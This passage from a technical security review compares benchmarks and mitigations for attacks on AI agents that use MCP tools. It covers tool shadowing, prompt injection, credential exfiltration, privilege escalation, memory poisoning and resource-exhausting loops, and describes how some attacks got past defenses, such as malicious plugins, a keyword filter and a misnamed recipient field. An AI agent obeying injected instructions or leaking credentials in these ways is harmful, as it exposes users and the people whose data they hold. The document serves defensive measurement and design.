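Several of these figures are misleading without the details. The exfiltration test leaked only the names of the available tools, and the researchers had explicitly asked for all of them. Without that request, the agents sometimes gave only the current tool's name or none at all. The OpenAI host scored 0% for injection because of errors in file paths, though it tried to follow the instructions every time. Cursor's low rate for tool shadowing comes from a limit on calling tools one after another, not from detecting the attack.

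The tests for the last two categories are also narrow. A host that stops because of a bad configuration file is weak evidence about agents that run up huge bills, and none of the 17 attacks poisons an agent's memory.

Fifteen attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate. Even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 82%. One of the two defenses that Yang and colleagues tried appeared to make Cursor more vulnerable to a tool with a misleading description, as successful attacks rose from 6 of 15 (40%) to 11 of 15 (73.3%). The researchers attributed the increase to randomness.

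### Why success rates can't be ranked across benchmarks

Attacks using poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in every attempt in MCPSecBench, in 36.5% of cases in MCPTox and in 20.21% in MCP Security Bench. These figures don't show which systems are safest, because the three benchmarks used different attacks, models and definitions of success. MCPTox, for example, counted tool calls without carrying them out.

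Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a comparison is meaningful if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Their examples come from jailbreaking, but the same problems arise with attacks on agents.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each harmful request and picking the most promising one, while the 31% came from generating only one response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. The gap may therefore reflect the number of tries more than the quality of the methods. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked an older model the same unmodified questions 50 times each,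 at a setting that made its answers more random, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions.

The second condition often fails because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. Suppose half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed. On the first system, the judge recognizes 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60%. On the second, the same judge recognizes 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures, which gives 46%. The second system appears much safer, even though the two are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

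Ranking categories by their success rates within a single benchmark is no more reliable. MCPSecBench reports higher success rates for exfiltration than for injection, but getting an agent to list its tools (exfiltration) is a different task from getting it to obey a text file (injection). Success rates are most useful for comparing the same system on the same attacks before and after a change.

### Why a laboratory rate is not an incident rate

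The number of incidents depends on both how many attempts reach the agent and what share of them succeed. Suppose an agent receives 2,000 hostile emails a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and someone tries once a year to get its user to install a malicious server, with a 50% chance of success. The expected number of incidents a year is 10 from the emails and 0.5 from the server, even though each email is only a hundredth as likely to work. The success rate also has to reflect real attacks, which may be cruder than a researcher's or more carefully aimed at one victim.

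Prompt injection attempts are hard to count. When Google searched a large archive of public web pages for them, many matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about injection. SecurityWeek reports that Google looked for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to influence search results, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most of what Google found came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking and did not use the advanced techniques in recent research.

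A search of public web pages for known injection patterns misses new patterns and any injections sent by email. Another study of the public web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), treats how common injections are and how well they work as separate questions. An operator needs both answers to estimate how many incidents to expect.

### The impact of each category

Even without reliable data on how often each kind of attack happens, an operator can compare the harm each would do. Attacks often harm people who did not choose to use the agent. If the agent leaks a mailbox, for instance, everyone who has written to that address loses some privacy.

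How soon someone notices an attack depends partly on what the operator records. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an inventory of what an agent can do and lists the information needed to spot each kind of risk. For a poisoned tool, that information includes a hash of the tool's description and the date of the last review. For leaks from memory, it includes a log of what the agent saved.

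The times in the table below are judgments based on how the attacks work, not measurements. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some harm twice. In every row, the evidence that an attack is possible is much stronger than the evidence of how often it happens.

| Category | Property harmed | Who bears the harm | Can anyone undo it? | Time to notice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
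| Tool shadowing | Integrity, and confidentiality if messages go astray | The user and the people they write to or pay | Rarely, once a message or payment has gone out | Days to months, because the log shows a normal call to a trusted tool | Moderate: tests in real hosts, but few that isolate cross-tool shadowing |
| Injection | Any of the three, depending on the agent's tools | The user, and anyone affected by the agent's actions | Depends on the action | Minutes for a strange message, perhaps never for a biased recommendation | Strong: many tests, including on current models |
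| Exfiltration | Confidentiality | The people and organizations the data is about | No, though the operator can replace leaked passwords | Often not until someone uses the data | Strong: vendors have confirmed and fixed several flaws |
| Privilege escalation | Confidentiality and integrity | The organization, and others whose data the agent can access | Partly, by revoking access and restoring records | Days to months if the log names only the agent | Moderate: the mechanism is well understood, but tests are small or simulated |
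| Denial of service | Availability, and money | Whoever pays for the model, and others who share the tools | Service can return, but the money and time are usually lost | Minutes in a chat, or until the next bill for a scheduled task | Moderate: controlled tests, including on a 2026 model |
| State corruption | Integrity, and availability if records disappear | Anyone who later relies on the records | Often, with backups and provenance, but not what the agent did in the meantime | Minutes for a deleted database, weeks or more for a false memory | Strong for memory: tests on several systems, and attempts by real companies |

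## The complete matrix: which mitigations cover which categories

The table below rates 16 mitigations against the six attack categories. "Prevents" means that a working mitigation defeats the usual form of the attack however the attacker words it. "Limits" means that it makes the attack succeed less often, reduces the damage, or protects against only some forms of the attack. "Repairs" means that it helps undo the damage, and "none" means that it has no effect on the attack.

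Ratings marked (M) are based on a published test against that category, though the test may have combined several mitigations. Ratings marked (A) are based only on reasoning about how the mitigation works.

| Mitigation | Tool shadowing | Injection | Exfiltration | Privilege escalation | Denial of service | State corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting servers and their descriptions | Limits (A) | None (A) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | None (M) | Limits (A) |
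| Pinning versions and approved definitions | Limits (A) | None (A) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | None (A) | None (A) |
| Separate contexts for unfamiliar servers | Prevents (A) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | None (A) | Limits (A) |
| Training the model | Limits (M) | Limits (M) | Limits (M) | Limits (M) | None (M) | Limits (M) |
| Screening incoming text | None (A) | Limits (M) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | None (M) | Limits (M) |
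| Fixed plans with rules on tool calls | None (A) | Prevents (M) | Limits (M) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) |
| Labels that travel with data | None (A) | Prevents (M) | Prevents (M) | Limits (A) | None (A) | Limits (A) |
| Approved recipients and destinations | Limits (A) | Limits (M) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | None (A) | None (A) |
| Scanning outgoing text for secrets | Limits (A) | None (A) | Limits (M) | None (A) | None (A) | None (A) |
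| Narrow credentials and fewer tools | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | Limits (M) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) |
| Sandboxes and system-call checks | Limits (A) | Limits (M) | Limits (A) | Limits (M) | Limits (A) | Limits (M) |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Limits (A) | Limits (M) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | None (A) | Limits (A) |
| Budgets and rate limits | None (A) | None (A) | Limits (A) | None (A) | Limits (M) | None (A) |
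| Enforced provenance for memories | None (A) | None (A) | Limits (A) | None (A) | None (A) | Prevents (M) |
| Backups and rollback | None (A) | Repairs (A) | None (A) | Repairs (A) | Repairs (A) | Repairs (M) |
| Logs the agent can't change | Repairs (A) | Repairs (A) | Repairs (A) | Repairs (A) | Repairs (A) | Repairs (A) |

Only 24 of the 96 ratings are based on a test, and three of those tests found no protection. Seven of the 24 are for injection and one is for tool shadowing. No mitigation in the table completely prevents privilege escalation or denial of service.

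### Ratings that may look wrong

Fixed plans and data labels are the strictest designs in the table, but they don't help with tool shadowing because they treat tool descriptions as trusted. Only separate contexts, a much simpler measure, prevent it.

Vetting, training and screening are all rated "none" for denial of service, based on tests by Yu and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. In those tests, a 2026 model, scanners and monitors all did little against resource-intensive loops.

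Budgets can limit exfiltration as well as cost. Errico and colleagues recommend rate limits against bulk theft because an agent limited to a few calls a minute takes longer to copy a customer database. Rate limits don't prevent the theft of a password, which can be sent in a single call.

Removing tools saves money, too. GitHub's official server had more than 90 tools when Errico and colleagues examined it, and their definitions took up over 46,000 tokens. If the host sends them all with each of 20 calls, they add 920,000 input tokens, or $2.76 at $3 per million. The whole 20-call task in the earlier example cost $0.645. (Discounts for repeated text would narrow the gap.)

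Some mitigations can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Errico and colleagues suggest sending all MCP traffic through one gateway that checks permissions, scans for secrets and keeps the log. If that gateway fails, every agent either loses its tools or continues without the checks, depending on how the operator configured the gateway. They recommend running redundant gateways and deciding in advance which should happen.

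They also published a matrix that maps 13 risks to five families of controls. Denial of service isn't one of the 13, although they recommend quotas on processor time, memory and disk. Neither authentication nor central governance has an entry for malicious instructions in a support ticket or email, which is a useful warning to a company that has invested mainly in those two. The matrix is based on argument rather than measurement, and its authors work for companies that sell security products.

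### What 13 products are designed to cover

*MCP-DPT*, from April 2026, compares 49 attacks on MCP systems with 13 defensive products and research tools. It counts a product or tool as covering an attack if its design could allow it to detect, block or constrain that attack. Coverage therefore doesn't measure how often the product or tool works.

Coverage is uneven even by this generous standard. Eleven of the 13 products cover tool poisoning and eight cover prompt injection. None covers attacks that overload the host. Only MCP-Guard, a proxy between the host and its servers, covers attacks that exhaust a server's resources, and only MindGuard covers memory poisoning.

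Those last two entries are doubtful. The paper describes MCP-Guard as a pattern scanner backed by two models that look for malicious content, and mentions no quota or budget. It describes MindGuard as a detector of poisoned tool descriptions, without explaining how it would detect a false memory.

The paper's tables also appear to contradict each other. In the attack-by-attack table, ToolHive, which manages the deployment of MCP servers, covers no registry or supply-chain attacks, but the summary table gives it 100% for that layer. MCIP-Guardian covers several registry attacks in the attack-by-attack table but gets 0% in the summary. MindGuard also gets 0% in the summary for the layer that includes memory poisoning, so there may be no product that covers that attack.

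The text has the same conflict. The abstract lists the supply chain among the persistent gaps, but according to the results, the registry layer has some of the strongest protection. An operator choosing a product should ignore the percentages and ask the vendor for a test against the particular attack.

### One benchmark on three platforms

A better test is to run the same attacks against systems with different mitigations. Niu and colleagues did this with SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 tasks released in June 2026. They ran it on the open-source personal agent OpenClaw and two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw. NemoClaw runs the agent's gateway and its tools under separate user accounts. SeClaw adds partial versions of eight defenses and leaves out some of OpenClaw's features.

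The tasks fall into four groups. In 100 of them, the user has a malicious skill, an add-on from a public marketplace. Another 60 tamper with the agent's memory or settings, 146 test whether credentials leak, and 100 are injections in documents the user asks the agent to read. Each task ran on a fresh installation of the real software with fake credentials planted in its files. Ordinary software, not a language model, scored the results. The attack success rates were:

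| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

All five models date from early 2026 or earlier. Newer models have resisted injection much better in their developers' tests, so these rates probably overstate the risk for an operator who has upgraded. The differences between platforms may also change with newer models, since SeClaw helped GPT-5.4 greatly but barely helped Gemini 3.1 Pro.

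Some skills include a plugin, which is code that runs inside the gateway. On OpenClaw and NemoClaw, malicious plugins succeeded in 100% of tasks with every model, because they copy the credentials before the model reads anything. They never succeeded on SeClaw, because it doesn't load plugins that come with skills. This also prevents SeClaw users from using legitimate plugins of this kind.

SeClaw's settings file also lacks the options that 6 of the 10 configuration attacks try to change. Excluding those 6 tasks and the 20 plugin tasks for both platforms would reduce SeClaw's average lead over OpenClaw from 18.6 points to between 13 and 15. Most of the lead would remain, but a noticeable part of it exists because SeClaw has fewer features to attack.

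### How much each mitigation helped

For seven of SeClaw's defenses, Niu and colleagues calculated how far attack success fell, compared with OpenClaw, on the attacks each defense should cover:

| Defense in SeClaw | Attacks it should cover | Drop in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of a skill's contents | Malicious plugins and scripts | 66 points |
| Audit of a skill's privileges | Hidden instructions in skills | 28 points |
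| Separate context for each task | Leaks from one task or agent to another | 14 points |
| Scanning output for secrets | All credential leaks | 12 points |
| Tying actions to the user's request | All injections | 9 points |
| Screening input | Three of the five kinds of injection | 6 points |
| Memory integrity | Three kinds of attack on memory | 1 point |

These figures come from comparing two whole platforms that differ in many ways, so they don't isolate the effect of each defense. The defenses were never switched on and off one at a time. Most of the 66 points, for instance, come from the missing plugin loader, which isn't an audit.

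The 6-point drop credited to input screening deserves even less confidence. All five kinds of injection together fell by about 9 points, so the two kinds that screening should *not* catch must have fallen by about 12 or 13, more than the kinds it should catch. The 28-point drop credited to the privilege audit is more believable, because SeClaw checks a skill's permissions before each operation, while OpenClaw's list of allowed tools only approves calls in advance and forbids nothing.

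Memory integrity in SeClaw combines an audit of the memory with snapshots that allow a rollback. It lowered the attack success rate by only one point, partly because snapshots only help after an attack has happened. But the audit should have caught something. It may have missed entries that the agent saved itself, as hashes and signatures do. Enforced provenance worked far better in Motwani's tests.

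### Leaks that moved to another channel

Closing one channel sometimes caused data to leak through another. On OpenClaw, an agent notifies people in free text, and the model can leave a password out. SeClaw replaces the free text with a form that has a required message field, and some models put the real credential in that field. GPT-5.4 leaked much less on SeClaw because it had been leaking through the free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro had often removed credentials from its free text but put them in the form, so the success rate of credential-leak attacks against it rose from 32.2% on OpenClaw to 41.1% on SeClaw.

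SeClaw also records fuller transcripts in its log, which helps investigators but gives the agent another place to find secrets. In one set of tasks, the user asks the agent to read the log and explain what happened. On a scale where 1 is fully secure, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on these tasks and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03.

The overall rates don't show some of this. With SeClaw on Opus 4.6, the rate for attacks through skills fell from 54% to 18%, but the rate for attacks on memory and settings rose from 10.0% to 31.7%, and the rate for injections rose from 17% to 23%. The total fell by only one point, and Niu and colleagues describe SeClaw's effect on the model as negligible.

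Whether SeClaw helps against credential leaks depends on the measure. With SeClaw, attacks on Opus succeeded in 17.1% of tasks, up from 8.2%, but Opus's security score, which gives more weight to valuable secrets such as database passwords, improved from 0.67 to 0.94. SeClaw would therefore suit an operator who cares mainly about the worst leaks, but not one who wants no leaks at all.

SafeClawArena leaves out availability, which Niu and colleagues call important but outside their threat model. A platform could therefore score perfectly and still let an attacker run up an unlimited bill. The benchmark is also a poor test of cross-tool shadowing, because its malicious add-ons mostly misuse the agent directly instead of changing how it uses a trusted tool.

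### How often tests find strong protection

The wider literature has the same shortage of measurements. In 98 sources, Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 safeguards and 660 explicit pairings of a safeguard with an attack. Only 278 of the pairings (42.1%) were tested directly. Protection was strong in 32 of those, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

"Strong" here means that the safeguard addresses the attack's core mechanism and that the attack rarely succeeds against it under the test conditions. Fewer than 5% of all pairings meet that standard. Some untested pairings may be good defenses, but these sources don't show which.

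Most of the safeguards act before or during an attack:

| Type of safeguard | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention, such as lists of approved tools | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detection, such as scanners | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment, such as sandboxes | 48 | 10.6% |
| Correction, such as cleaning a poisoned memory | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery, such as notifying those affected | 2 | 0.4% |

The figure of two is approximate. Before resolving their differences, the two coders agreed on the type of a safeguard 69% of the time, and one had listed 412 safeguards while the other had listed 218. Logging can also count as either detection or recovery. But correction and recovery together make up 16 of the 452, and they would still be a small share if a few entries moved.

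These numbers measure what researchers write about, so they may understate how prepared operators are. Companies have long kept backups and revoked stolen passwords without presenting either as a defense for agents. The gap matters most for problems specific to agents, such as tracing everything an agent did because of one false memory.

### Why two zeros can mean different things

A strong test result can be misleading about what provides the protection. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two pairs of defenses that both reduced attack success to 0%.

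The first pair was a confirmation gate and rules on the arguments of tool calls. Before a risky call, the gate checked for a record that the user had confirmed it. The platform wrote that record, so an email claiming that the user had agreed did not affect the check. The second pair was a system prompt telling the model to ignore outside instructions and a filter for suspicious keywords.

Yin ran 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 versions of the attack, and 20 benign scenarios. Without defenses, 33.3% of the attacks succeeded. Both pairs of defenses blocked every attack, but the agent completed all 20 benign tasks with the first pair and none with the second.

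The model's behavior explains the difference. With the first pair, the model tried to make the harmful call in about half the cases, and the gate blocked it every time. With the second, it still proposed the call in 23.3% of cases but usually left the arguments empty, so those calls had no effect. The second pair's protection lasts only as long as the model keeps leaving the arguments empty.

Yin tested each defense separately over seven rounds, with the attacker rewriting the text after every failure. The share of attacks that got past the keyword filter rose from 20.0% to 83.3%, while the confirmation gate and the cautious prompt let none through in any round. The attacker's persistence therefore didn't reveal that the gate depended on a record and the prompt on the model's caution. An operator could see that only by looking at how each defense worked.

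The same pairs produced different results on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Confirmation gate and argument rules | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Cautious prompt and keyword filter | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| AgentDojo's own tool filter | 0.0% | 25.0% |

In this AgentDojo setting, some attacks succeeded against the second pair, as Yin's argument predicts, but the pair no longer reduced the completion of legitimate tasks. The gap of 20 completed tasks to none was therefore specific to Yin's scenarios. The difference in attack success between the two pairs was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.056), and in AgentDojo's other three settings the first pair was not significantly better than no defense.

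The first pair's guarantee also had gaps. All three attacks that got through changed the user's password. The rule compared recipients with an approved list, and a password change has no recipient, so the rule allowed it. The check also never ran on emails, because the rule looked for a field called "recipient" or "to", and the field in AgentDojo's email tool is named "recipients".

A list of approved recipients sometimes cannot separate attacks from legitimate payments. In one banking task, the user wants to pay a new landlord whose account number is also the attacker's, so approving the number lets every attack through and leaving it out blocks the rent.

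In the matrix, "prevents" applies to mitigations whose decisions don't depend on the model's judgment. These mitigations can still fail. Yin cites a test of a provenance gate for memory in which no attacks succeeded while the records were intact, but 8.8% succeeded once 10% of the confirmations were forged. An operator relying on such a gate should first make sure that the agent can't write to the records.

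### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a company's agent receives 1,000 hostile emails and documents a year and obeys 2% of them. Half of the obeyed instructions aim to steal data, and the rest have other aims, such as making a false payment. Without further mitigations, the company can expect 20 harmful events a year.

The company considers two improvements. One blocks 90% of outgoing leaks. The other is a better model that obeys half as many hostile instructions.

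| Setup | Data thefts | Other harmful events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Leak blocking | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Better model | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

The better model slightly outperforms leak blocking because it reduces both kinds of harm, even though it stops only half of the attacks it faces. With both improvements in place, ten of every eleven remaining events do not involve data theft. The company would therefore gain little from a second leak blocker and should spend any additional money on securing payments.

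The ranking depends heavily on the share of attacks that aim at theft. Leak blocking on its own beats the better model once that share exceeds about 56%. At 90%, leak blocking would leave 3.8 events, compared with 10 for the better model.

The assumption that every event counts equally matters even more. If a theft costs $50,000 and any other event costs $1,000, the expected yearly loss is $510,000 with neither improvement, $255,000 with the better model, $60,000 with leak blocking and $30,000 with both. Few companies know these costs well, but even a rough estimate is better than assuming that a leaked customer database costs as much as a wrongly scheduled meeting.

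The 90% figure is also optimistic. In SafeClawArena, the credential leak rate averaged 42.6% on OpenClaw and was 12 percentage points lower on SeClaw, a reduction of a little over a quarter. At that rate, leak blocking would leave about 17 events a year on its own and 8.6 with the better model.

The calculation also assumes that attackers don't react. If every attacker whose leak failed switched to a payment, leak blocking would leave the total at 20. The better model might also refuse mainly the crude thefts that the blocker would have caught anyway. That overlap matters much less, since it could raise the combined total only from 5.5 to 6.

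Changing the number of hostile items scales every row by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The number of events in a particular year can differ from the average of 5.5. If events were independent, the chance of a year with none would be only about 0.4%, but related successes come in clusters, which makes such a year more likely.

The table doesn't show how often the mitigations disrupt legitimate work. If the agent sends 20,000 legitimate messages a year and the leak blocker wrongly stops 1% of them, it causes 200 interruptions a year to prevent nine thefts. That is probably worthwhile for a law firm but not for a restaurant's booking assistant.
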